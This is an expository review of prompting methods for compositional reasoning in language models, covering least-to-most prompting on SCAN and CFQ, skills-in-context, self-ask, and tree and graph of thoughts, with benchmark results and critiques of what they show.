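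Chains failed here because the model translated phrases combining "around" with "twice" or "thrice" in one step, and none of the mapping exemplars showed that combination. Given "run around left thrice" as part of a longer command, for example, it repeated the action three times instead of twelve. Least-to-most prompting made the model translate "run around left" first, so it then only had to triple the result.

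The model failed on 13 of the 3,920 commands in the test set, and it had split all 13 correctly. In six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", in one case repeating an action 9 times instead of 12. In the other seven it treated "after" as "and", so it produced the right actions in the wrong order.

### Whether this is compositional generalisation

A sceptic could say that people had already done the hard part. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that SCAN has only about 20 grammar rules. Zhou and colleagues chose the mapping exemplars to cover the meaning of every word, worked out how to split the commands, and showed the model how to do it. Drozdov and colleagues compare the splitting to working through an arithmetic expression, where a fixed order of operations determines what to do first. Every phrase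 also has the same translation wherever it occurs ("walk twice" is always WALK WALK), so the partial answers can be combined without changing them.

The prompt also removed some of the novelty that SCAN's splits were built to test. Zhou and colleagues report the same accuracy on every split, including the "jump" split. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) classes that split as a test of strong systematicity, which here means using a word in longer commands after seeing it only in isolation. But the mapping exemplars include "jump left" and "jump right thrice", so a high score on that split is weak evidence of this ability.

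The model still had to generalise. The test commands needed at least 24 actions, while the longest output in the mapping exemplars had 8. The model had to split commands it had not seen, and to apply "thrice" to the result of "around", which no mapping exemplar demonstrated. It also had to reverse the order of two long phrases joined by "after", when the only mapping exemplar with that word was "walk after run". All 13 failures occurred at two of these new combinations of familiar parts.

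So the result seems to be a limited kind of compositional generalisation, because the model followed a procedure that people had supplied. Nye and colleagues' 2020 system, which also solved SCAN, had to find the rules from examples. Supplying the procedure clearly helps, since the length split is still difficult for language models trained on its shorter commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy fell as the required output grew longer, both after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

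### Extending the method to CFQ

CFQ's questions are harder to split than SCAN's commands, and their vocabulary is too large for one prompt. The translation of a phrase also depends on the rest of the sentence, so a model cannot reliably translate phrases in isolation. In a question about "an art director and editor of M0", where M0 stands for a film, "art director" translates to someone who art-directed M0. In "What was produced by an art director that M1 and M2 employed", it translates to someone whose profession is art director.

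Drozdov and colleagues dealt with these problems in three steps. First, they used a series of prompts to make the model parse the sentence into a tree of clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. Second, a program compared this tree with those of 1,000 questions from the training set and picked 4 to 35 exemplars that covered as many parts of the new question as possible. Third, the program turned the tree into a sequence of simpler but complete questions, such as "What was directed by M3", which the model translated in order before translating the original.

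With code-davinci-002, this method scored 95.0 per cent on average across the three CFQ splits with maximum compound divergence. The best earlier system, which had an architecture specialised for learning grammars, scored 90.9 per cent when trained on the full training set. A general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 49.5 per cent. On COGS, the benchmark with systematic gaps in its training data, the method scored 99.2 per cent with a pool of 89 exemplars and 28 fixed ones.

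These splits answer part of the objection to SCAN. An algorithm rather than a person made them, the exemplars came only from the training set, and a dozen hand-written examples could not have covered the whole vocabulary. Drozdov and colleagues also note that the intermediate questions were new to the model, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

People still supplied much of the procedure. They designed the parsing prompts and the matching rules, and spent about an hour giving 52 database properties readable names. The program also identified the parts each question needed and added examples of them to the prompt. The headline score therefore doesn't isolate what decomposition added. On a sample of 500 questions, with a simpler program choosing exemplars that had similar words, direct answers scored 80.8 per cent and chains scored 87.2 per cent. Both baselines used voting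 over 16 samples. The full method scored 94.4 per cent, but because it chose its exemplars differently, even the 7-point gain over chains can't all be credited to solving subproblems in order.

### Mathematics and the difficulty of finding subproblems

The gains on mathematics were much smaller. Zhou and colleagues used a single exemplar, the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, and had the model list and solve the subproblems in one reply. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.9 to 62.4 per cent. It rose from 39.1 to 45.2 per cent on problems that needed at least five steps, but fell by about 2 points on two-step problems.

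Most of the remaining failures came from the decomposition. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the subproblems themselves, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed. The gains were larger on DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions, most of which are trivial to break down. On questions with numerical answers, accuracy rose from 59.6 to 73.4 per cent for passages about American football and from 74.8 to 82.5 per cent for the rest.

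Decomposition prompts also transferred poorly between subjects. An example that showed how to split an arithmetic problem did not help the model split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. The words in a SCAN command and their order of precedence determine its subproblems, but for an unfamiliar real problem, choosing useful subproblems may be most of the difficulty in solving it.

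### Naming the skills

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, use a single prompt to show the model both individual skills and how to combine them. The prompt begins with a short list of skills, such as putting words in a list or finding a word's last letter, each with an example. A few worked examples follow, usually two, with each step labelled with the skill it uses. The new problem comes last, and the model solves it in one reply.

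With ChatGPT, this method scored 100 per cent on lists of twelve words in the last-letter task, compared with 72.5 per cent for chains of thought. The latter was more than twice code-davinci-002's score with chains, although the prompts were different. Naming the skills was not the only change, because the new examples also kept a running list of letters that grew by one at each step, much as in least-to-most prompting.

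An experiment on another task isolates the effect of the skill names better. The model had to pick numbers from a list of eight to get the largest possible sum, without picking two neighbours. Chains scored 72 per cent and the full prompt 98 per cent. Removing only the list of skills lowered the full prompt's score to 94 per cent, while removing only the skill names from the steps lowered it to 82 per cent. The model seems to have benefited more from seeing how each step used a skill than from the descriptions of the skills.

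Chen and colleagues argue that least-to-most prompting does not suit tasks such as long multiplication, because it solves subproblems one after another, while the dependencies between subproblems in these tasks branch and merge. The subproblems can always be put in a linear order, but it is harder to write exemplars that show how to find one.

The prompts Chen and colleagues wrote also led models to use skills that the prompts did not list. In one geometry problem, for example, the model named and applied the angle bisector theorem and Heron's formula. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 24 per cent of the skills that GPT-4 used came from its own training, and its accuracy was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for a strong chain-of-thought prompt. This is closer to what people want from compositional generalisation than SCAN is, because the model had to choose some of the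 skills itself. It is also harder to verify, because nobody knows which combinations of theorems appeared in the model's training data. When Chen and colleagues examined errors on four tasks, including MATH, the most common cause was a basic skill missing from the prompt.

### The compositionality gap and self-ask

A model can know every fact that a question requires and still get the question wrong. For example, it may know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971, yet give another year when asked when the book's author was born. Press and colleagues found this failure in GPT-3 models in 2022 and named it the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures the gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it gets every separate step right.

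In response, Press and colleagues proposed a prompting method called self-ask. Its exemplars show a model writing a follow-up question, answering it, and repeating this until it can answer the original question. For the example above, the model would first ask who wrote the book, write "John Boyne", and then ask when John Boyne was born. Unlike least-to-most prompting, self-ask does not list the subproblems in advance, so the model can word each question using the last answer.

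Writing the intermediate answer turns the second step into an ordinary factual question. Otherwise, the model has to find that answer and use it in a single pass. Research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often retrieve the intermediate answer internally but don't use it in their later layers.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on four two-step tasks, giving ten exemplars with inputs and outputs but no working. The gap shrank from 72 per cent for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 per cent for the largest (405 billion), but it did not improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Models that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning did better. The gap fell from 49 per cent for GPT-4o to 18 per cent for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and from 41 to 31 per cent for DeepSeek's models. OpenAI has not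 published enough about o4-mini to explain its larger drop.

Small models still often fail to combine facts they have learned. The three tested in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), with 1 to 2 billion parameters, had learned nearly every fact behind 20 two-step questions but answered only 11 or 12 of them correctly in the first wording. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. Stating the facts in the prompt does not necessarily help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters, after basic training on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a two-step question whose facts were all stated in a few short sentences.

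### Decomposition prompts on newer models

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models still benefit from explicit subquestions. The researchers gave nine models hand-checked decompositions of 1,433 factual questions from six datasets. In one version, the prompt listed all the subquestions and the model answered them in a single reply. In another, the model received one subquestion per call, with earlier answers filled in.

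For models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the gains were often large. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, the single-reply version raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 45.5 to 72.3 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from the exemplars in its prompt, since the direct prompt had none.

GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, gained almost nothing from breaking problems into subquestions. Across the three models and six datasets, answering the subquestions in a single reply changed accuracy by an average of −0.7 points, and answering each one in a separate call lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. The model could not see the original question in those separate calls, and *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding the problem from later stages can hurt performance.

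Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have already learned to break down such questions. GPT-5.1 also ran with its reasoning switched on, so it could have broken questions down itself even when asked to answer them "directly". It answered only 53.9 per cent of one dataset's questions correctly even though it had been given a correct decomposition, which suggests that many of its errors came from missing or mistaken facts.

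*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar result on a different kind of task. It tested nine models on planning experiments to identify an unknown mechanism, with and without explicit four-step instructions. With the instructions, graders gave all nine models higher average scores for predictive reasoning. Changes in how often the models identified the right mechanism ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

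Decomposition can also help detect wrong answers. Madhwal and colleagues asked each question both directly and through subquestions, and treated the model as not knowing the answer if the two results differed. This identified wrong answers better than standard ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, even for models that the subquestions did not make more accurate.

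## Searching a tree of thoughts

Least-to-most prompting commits the model to a list of subproblems before it has solved any of them. This works badly when the right first step becomes clear only after trying several. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses such problems with a search program that builds a tree, using the model both to write candidate thoughts and to evaluate them.

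In the 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, guided by rules of thumb. The chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions using rules that people had programmed, while the Go program AlphaGo learned to evaluate Go positions. Yao and colleagues prompted a general-purpose language model to evaluate partial solutions, with no extra training.

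### Four design choices

Each node of the tree is a state, s = [x, r₁, …, rᵢ], which contains the problem x and the thoughts on the path so far. To apply the method to a new task, someone has to decide how big a thought is, how the model generates candidates, how it evaluates states, and in what order the program searches.

A thought should be small enough for the model to write several sensible versions of it, but large enough to judge whether it helps. A single token is usually too small for the model to judge, and a whole book is too long for it to write coherently. Yao and colleagues used one equation for the Game of 24, a word or two for crosswords and a short plan for a writing task.

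When thoughts are long, such as paragraphs, the model can sample each candidate independently from the same prompt, because two samples are rarely alike. Independent samples of short thoughts, such as equations or crossword words, would often repeat each other, so the model proposes a list of different candidates in one reply.

The evaluator, here the same model with a different prompt, can rate each state separately, with a number from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It bases this value on a few steps of lookahead and on common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24, or that no English word begins with "tzxc". When a quality is hard to rate in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage, the model compares all the candidates and votes for the best. The program can repeat either kind of evaluation and combine the results, which takes more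 computation but makes the judgement more reliable.

Breadth-first search keeps a fixed number of states, b, at each depth:

1. Start with the problem as the only state.
2. Generate up to k next thoughts for every state kept so far.
3. Evaluate all the new states.
4. Keep the b best and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set depth, then write an answer from the best state.

Depth-first search follows one path as far as it seems worthwhile:

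1. Generate up to k next thoughts for the current state and sort them by promise.
2. Evaluate the state that the first thought leads to.
3. If its value is no higher than a set threshold, prune it, which means abandoning it and everything that could follow from it, and try the next thought on the list.
4. Otherwise, move to that state and start again from step 1.
5. When a list runs out, go back to the parent state and continue with its list.

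The program records an answer whenever a path reaches full length. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for the Game of 24, which takes three steps, and depth-first search for crosswords, which take up to ten.

### The Game of 24

With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model's first proposals might include 4 + 9 = 13 and 13 − 9 = 4. The first leaves 10, 13 and 13. No combination of these gives 24, so a good evaluator labels the state "impossible" and the program drops it. The second leaves 4, 4 and 10. Adding the two 4s leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24. But 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24, so the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

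In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder puzzles from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. The evaluator judged every state three times.

| Method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| One chain | 4.0 |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0 |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33 |
| Best of 100 chains | 49 |
| Tree, one state kept | 45 |
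| Tree, five states kept | 74 |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. On most tasks, only someone who already knew the answer could pick out the right attempt, but for these puzzles a program can check a finished expression exactly, as *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) does with a standard algebra library. A user could therefore achieve the 49 per cent in practice. That makes it a fairer comparison for the tree than the 9 per cent from self-consistency, which counts a correct answer only if it is the most common one.

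The tree needs many model calls. Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, report an average of 109.1 calls per Game of 24 puzzle when the tree keeps five states at each step, and more than 200 per crossword. Generating candidates for the Game of 24 should take about eleven calls, one for the first step and five for each of the next two, so most of the calls are for evaluation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that the method makes a model about 100 times as expensive to run.

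Searching a tree of thoughts is worth the extra computation if early mistakes seriously harm the final answer, the model can recognise a bad partial solution, and the search makes better use of that computation than extra chains would.

### How costly early mistakes are

About 60 per cent of GPT-4's chains had failed after the first step, because the three remaining numbers could no longer make 24. A chain that begins with "4 + 9" on the puzzle above, for example, has already failed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, found that Llama models also had most trouble with the early steps. At each of the first two steps, fewer than a quarter of the candidates could still lead to a solution. At the third step, where only two numbers remain, more than 78 per cent could, even with a model of 8 billion parameters.

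The Game of 24 is an extreme case, because it offers many first moves and no way to repair a bad one. Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested tree search on logic puzzles in which each of three characters either always lies or always tells the truth. It raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 40 to 52 per cent on these puzzles, and from 10 to 34 per cent on the Game of 24. On a sample of 100 GSM8K word problems, Yao and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4's score only from 86 to 90 per cent. Early mistakes also matter less when a model abandons a dead end and starts again within its own trace.

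### How well models judge partial solutions

Tree search needs some ability to judge which states are promising. When Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, pruned states of the Game of 24 at random, accuracy fell steeply. But when GPT-4 generated the thoughts, using the weaker GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 to evaluate them lowered accuracy only from 76 to 72 per cent, at about a fifth of the cost.

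A weak generator reduced performance much more than a weak evaluator did. In Yao and colleagues' version of this experiment, GPT-4 with a GPT-3.5 evaluator solved 64 per cent of the puzzles, while GPT-3.5 with a GPT-4 evaluator solved 31 per cent. A search can only choose among the steps the generator proposes. When Chen, Wang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator, tree search scored at most 1.9 per cent, whichever evaluator they used, compared with 2.3 per cent for a direct answer.

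Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better generators but not much better evaluators. Their results support the second claim only for evaluators above a certain size. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, enlarging the evaluator from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy from 33.4 to 33.8 per cent, but a 2-billion-parameter evaluator gave only 10.8 per cent, about the same as an ordinary chain of thought.

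Tree search needs a more accurate evaluator on programming tasks. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, had a 13-billion-parameter model write database queries and short programs to solve GSM8K problems. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples several complete programs and returns the one the evaluator scores highest. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they scored each program against the correct result and then flipped a fixed share of the scores at random. Tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80 per cent of the time or less, and began to do better at about 90 per cent.

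Few real evaluators were that good. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher 94 per cent of the time on GSM8K but only about 76 per cent of the time on the two database datasets. Showing evaluators the result of running each program helped, and brought GPT-3.5 to 90 per cent on the easier database dataset. Even so, with the best evaluator tested in a full search, tree search scored 67.5 per cent on that dataset and re-ranking scored 70.3 per cent. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

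In these searches, the model first completed each partial program, and the evaluator then judged the finished version. Preliminary tests had shown that models struggled to judge unfinished programs, which the original method requires them to do. This weakness probably does not show in the Game of 24, because a few sums are enough to test three remaining numbers and a search that keeps five states can tolerate some misjudgements. The 90 per cent threshold comes from a single generator and two kinds of task, so it may not hold for others.

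The crossword experiment shows how a wrong judgement can spoil a search. Tree search filled in 60 per cent of words correctly, compared with 15.6 per cent for chains, and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes pruned correct solutions because it did not recognise a rare word, such as "agend", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues switched pruning off, the search found three solutions it had missed. But accuracy on words fell to 41.5 per cent, so pruning helped overall despite its errors.

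### Search or more samples

With GPT-4, the tree generated 5,500 tokens per puzzle and solved 74 per cent, while 100 chains generated 6,700 tokens and solved 49 per cent. The tree's advantage is less clear on price, since it cost 74 cents per puzzle and the chains cost 47. Many chains can share one prompt, but a tree needs a new prompt for every state it expands or evaluates.

More chains would probably not have closed the gap. If each chain had a 4 per cent chance of success on every puzzle, 100 chains would solve about 98 per cent of puzzles (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). The 100 chains solved only half, so the successes must have been concentrated on some puzzles, with almost none on the others. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra sampling reduces random error but can leave a shared, systematic error unchanged.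 A search can help with such an error if it makes the model consider first steps it would hardly ever choose.

Wang, Jain and colleagues compared methods at equal numbers of tokens and calls. With GPT-4, the tree still did much better on the Game of 24, because the other methods stopped improving early. With GPT-3.5, self-consistency beat the tree by a wide margin. Yao and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 solved 19 per cent of games with the tree and 3 per cent with a single chain, so whether the tree comes out ahead with that model depends on the baseline. On ordinary mathematics and question answering, Wang, Jain and colleagues found that self-consistency usually matched or beat other, more elaborate methods, including least-to-most prompting.

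Revision is another way to use the computation. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence unrelated to the other three. A GPT-4 grader gave passages written with a chain of thought an average of 6.93 out of 10 and passages written with a tree 7.56, and people who compared them blind also preferred the ones written with a tree. But direct answers that GPT-4 revised repeatedly, without a tree, scored 7.67.

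### New combinations

None of these tasks holds out combinations of known parts. The Game of 24 test set contains puzzles that people find hard, but nobody made sure that their solutions combine operations in ways that don't appear in the exemplars or the training data. The puzzles and their ranking were also on a public website. A suitable test might remove from a model's training data every puzzle that needs a division followed by a subtraction, then test the model on those puzzles.

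The rise from 4 to 74 per cent is therefore evidence that search helps. GPT-4 could already do each step, and the program kept it from committing to a bad one. Search could also help with new combinations, because the evaluator can reject a familiar but unsuitable step so that the program can try a less common one. But it could hurt if the evaluator gives low ratings to whatever looks unfamiliar, as it did with "agend".

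### Later tree methods

Many later systems use Monte Carlo tree search, a method first developed for games. The program picks a promising partial solution, adds a next step, often has the model continue to a full answer, and passes the resulting score back to every state on the path. A common rule for choosing where to go next is to take the state with the highest value of

q/n + c√(ln N / n)

where q is the total score from attempts that passed through the state, n the number of those attempts, N the number that passed through its parent, and c a constant. The first term favours states that have done well, and the second favours states that the program has rarely tried. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, consider this more robust than asking a model for its impression of each state when early steps are misleading or only a finished answer can be scored.

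Other papers try to reduce the computation the search needs. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) prunes states that add nothing sufficiently new to those already explored. It calculates that such a rule could remove an average of 88.2 per cent of states in the Game of 24. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81 per cent accuracy on the puzzle with 15,300 tokens. Sel and colleagues' figures for the original tree add up to about 19,400 tokens, including prompts. Sel and colleagues also got 71 per cent accuracy by having GPT-4 write out the whole search in a single call.

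*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) chooses an explicit action for each branch, because random sampling tends to produce similar candidates. The program then makes the model begin its text with words that fit the action. In an argument for banning single-use plastics, one action is to give an example of a successful ban. The model's next claim must then begin with "For example", and the model continues with California's ban.

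On 90 creative-writing prompts with eight responses each, this gave an average of 4.9 meaningfully different responses, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary tree, and the responses also scored higher for quality. The trees were only one step deep, so the experiment tested branching but not search.

Because the program records every action, Bamberger and colleagues could also fit a statistical model that predicts an argument's quality from its sequence of actions. They used it to find promising sequences that the search had not yet tried. This comes closer to testing new combinations of known parts, although the language model may well have seen arguments with the same structure in training.

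### Outside search and current models

According to an August 2026 survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, search helps most when the final answer can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming. They report typical gains of 10 to 40 per cent on such tasks, but these are measured against a single chain, which uses far less computation. On open-ended tasks the gains are usually marginal. Search can lower accuracy when the evaluator's scores correlate poorly with correctness, because a longer search has more chances to find a wrong answer that scores well. For easy problems, they recommend re-ranking or a small self-consistency vote.

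They also propose that researchers report the cost of each part of a search, using the approximation

C ≈ 2P₁T₁ + 2P₂T₂ + V

where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and evaluator, T₁ and T₂ the numbers of tokens they process, and V the cost of any outside check. By this formula, an 8-billion-parameter evaluator costs about a ninth as much per token as a 70-billion-parameter one. That supports Chen, Wang and colleagues' advice to pair a large generator with a small evaluator.

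Researchers have not settled how much an outside search adds to the strongest reasoning models. The equal-budget results above come from models of 2023 and 2024 that did not search much on their own. Current models can try alternatives and backtrack before they answer, so an outside tree may repeat work the model already does. It could still help by forcing the model to consider different first steps, or by giving it access to a reliable checker. In September 2026, Cai and colleagues still listed evaluation at equal budgets among the field's central open problems.

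## Merging partial solutions in a graph of thoughts

Tree search does not combine its branches, so if one branch gets the first half of a problem right and another gets the second half right, the program has to choose between them. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by letting a model write a new thought from several earlier ones.

The graph of thoughts framework has four parts, (G, T, E, R). G is the graph of thoughts so far. T is a set of transformations that change the graph. E is a scoring function, like the evaluator in tree search, and R is a ranking function that returns the best-scoring thoughts.

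The framework has three main transformations. Generating produces k new thoughts from one thought v and adds the edges (v, v₁), …, (v, vₖ). Refining rewrites a thought v to improve it and adds a loop from v to itself. Aggregating produces one new thought v⁺ from k existing thoughts and adds the edges (v₁, v⁺), …, (vₖ, v⁺).

A tree can express generating, and also refining if each revision counts as a new child, but not aggregating, because the merged thought v⁺ has several parents. In their later survey, Besta and colleagues compare aggregation to dynamic programming, which solves subproblems and combines their answers.

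### Sorting by splitting and merging

The main example is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. GPT-3.5 lost track of how often each digit occurred once the list got long. For 32 digits, the procedure is:

1. The model splits the list into two lists of 16.
2. It sorts each half five times, and a program keeps the best version of each.
3. It merges the two sorted halves ten times, and the program keeps the best merge.
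4. It tries ten times to repair that merge, and the program keeps the best result.

Longer lists are also split into pieces of 16 digits, which the model merges in pairs. With the published settings, a list of 128 digits takes 151 model responses.

The program scores each attempt by its error, X + Y. X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Y is the total, across the ten digits, of the differences between how often each digit occurs in the output and in the input. Suppose the input is [4, 1, 3, 1, 2] and the model returns [1, 3, 2, 4]. X is 1 because 3 comes before 2, and Y is 1 because the output has one 1 instead of two and the other digits match. The error is 2, while the correct list, [1, 1, 2, 3, 4], has an error of 0.

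Besta and colleagues print a complete run that shows how much the procedure relies on this score. Four of the five attempts at the first half dropped a 1, and four of the five at the second half dropped a 6. None of the ten merges was correct, and the best ones were missing only one digit, a 1. Of the ten attempts to repair the chosen merge, one succeeded, one was no better and eight made the list worse. The successful attempt gave a wrong explanation, listing eleven missing digits when only one was missing.

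### Results compared with trees

Besta and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 lists of each length. On lists of 128 digits, the graph's median error was about 62 per cent lower than the tree's, and the graph cost over 31 per cent less. The advantage grew with length. Compared with a second tree, which had fewer branches but more levels, the graph was negligibly better at 32 digits, but its median error was 61 per cent lower at 64 and 69 per cent lower at 128. At 64 digits, the graph's median error was also 65 per cent lower than a chain of thought's, though the chain was much cheaper.

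These percentages measure mistakes per list, not how many lists the model sorted correctly. In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) reran the 128-digit task with GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 lists. The tree averaged 18.4 mistakes at a cost of 15.9 cents per list, and the graph averaged 12.7 mistakes at 5.0 cents.

In this rerun, the tree method generated several sorted versions of the whole 128-digit list, kept the best and tried to repair it. The graph method split the list first, so the comparison measures the combined effect of splitting and merging. Besta and colleagues attribute the gain to solving simpler subtasks and combining the results.

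They report that the graph also did better than the other methods on three further tasks. To find the elements that two sets share, the model compares each part of the second set with the whole of the first and joins the results. Joining is easy because the model only has to append one list to another, and it did this correctly ten times out of ten in the printed run. To count the countries named in a text, the model counts them in each passage and adds the counts.

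The last task is to combine four overlapping non-disclosure agreements into one. No program can score this exactly, so the model rates each draft for redundancy and for how much information it retains. In the printed example, the model rated the same draft three times for redundancy and gave it 5, 8 and 7 out of 10, so small differences in these scores mean little.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also compare the topologies in theory. The latency of a final thought is the number of steps needed to reach it from the start. Its volume is the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to it and so could have influenced it. In the table, N is the total number of thoughts and k is the branching factor (or the number of separate chains).

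| Topology | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k |
| Tree | logₖ N | O(logₖ N) |
| Graph that branches and then merges | logₖ N | N |

Suppose one thought leads to two, those two lead to four, and the four then merge into two and finally into one. The last of these ten thoughts is four steps from the start, and its volume is nine because all nine others could have influenced it. The last thought in a chain of ten has the same volume but is nine steps from the start. In a binary tree with four levels, a final thought is three steps from the start, but only the three earlier thoughts on its path could have influenced it.

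The graph's low latency depends on running branches in parallel. In Fricke and colleagues' tests, sorting 128 digits with the graph took 259 seconds when the calls ran one after another and 30 seconds when they ran in parallel. The tree also sped up, from 452 to 39 seconds, which reduced the graph's lead from 193 seconds to 9.

Volume measures possible influence but does not guarantee that information is preserved. In the sorting example, the merge prompt contains only the two sorted halves. If a digit is missing from one of them, the model cannot detect the error until the repair step, where the prompt includes the original list again.

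### Who designs the graph

A person draws the graph of operations in advance, and it stays fixed while the model works. For sorting, that person supplies merge sort, a standard algorithm. The scoring program counts how often each of the ten digits appears in the input, and it could write the sorted list from those counts alone. For set intersection, the score is calculated from the correct intersection, so the program needs the answer before it can choose between attempts.

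The results therefore show that GPT-3.5 could carry out the steps of a given algorithm, and that organising those steps as a graph reduced its errors. They are weak evidence of compositional generalisation because the model did not have to break down the problem itself. In least-to-most prompting, the model at least had to work out where to split each new command. Several later systems automate more of the design.

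In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) trained a small separate network to build the graph. At each step, this network adds a layer of operations, removes the last layer or stops. People still define the operations, such as splitting a list or merging two lists. To keep costs down, they replaced GPT-3.5 with a simulation. They measured how often GPT-3.5 succeeded at each operation for each problem size, and the simulation succeeded at random with the same probability.

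Across five tasks, the network solved 94 per cent of simulated problems of the sizes used in training, and 75 per cent across all sizes tested, including larger ones. It used more operations on larger problems, even beyond the training range, so it had learned something general about when to split. This is a form of length generalisation by the small network, not the language model.

The study compared the network only with direct prompting, so we don't know whether it matches a graph drawn by hand. The simulation also treats all problems of the same size as equally hard. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on particular problems, as GPT-4 did on the Game of 24, so retrying probably works better in the simulation than in practice.

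Fricke and colleagues' framework lets an operation add or remove later operations while the program runs. It made existing methods 1.9 to 35.4 times faster by running calls in parallel and reusing stored results. But the sorting graph they tested never changes during a run, as they acknowledge, so that experiment cannot show whether an adaptive graph gives better answers.

*Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) gives the language model more control. The model proposes the first thoughts and then adds further layers, choosing which earlier thoughts each new thought depends on. If a thought is too complex to handle directly, it gets its own nested graph, up to a set depth.

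Developers can also train a model to branch and merge as it writes. In *ThreadWeaver* (2025), the model can start several threads of text, each written without access to the others, and then join their results before continuing. *Parallel-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a similar skill for mathematics. Early in training, the model used parallel threads to explore, but later it used them mainly to check its work in several ways.

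In *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) let threads send messages to each other before they finish, so the model can stop an unpromising thread early. They fine-tuned a model to solve 25 × 25 Sudoku puzzles this way, which were still difficult for leading reasoning models without tools.

### The shape of the task and the shape of the method

A chain can carry out a task whose branches merge. The dependency graph for sorting also depends on the algorithm. Merge sort gives a graph that branches and merges, while inserting numbers one at a time into a sorted list gives a chain.

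*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that a transformer can work through a dependency graph one node at a time, using a number of written steps proportional to the graph's size. Separate calls to the model can still help because each has a shorter input, and a program can run them in parallel and check each result. Experiments are needed to determine whether these benefits outweigh the extra computation.

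*Reasoning Topology Matters* (Huang, 2026) compared the three topologies directly, using three models from 2024. In the graph method, called Network-of-Thought, the model first writes a graph of facts, subgoals and conclusions, each with a confidence score. A program then repeatedly picks an unresolved thought for the model to expand, prioritising thoughts that are uncertain, that others depend on or that conflict with another thought. The program normally stops when confidence in the conclusions is high enough.

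Huang expected chains to do best on GSM8K and trees on the Game of 24. Huang expected graphs to do best on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from two documents, and on ProofWriter, where the model draws logical conclusions from many premises. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, as checked by a program.

| Task | Model | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 91.0 | 76.5 | 91.5 |
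| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.0 | 63.5 | 91.5 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| Game of 24 | Llama 3.3 70B | 48.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Game of 24 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
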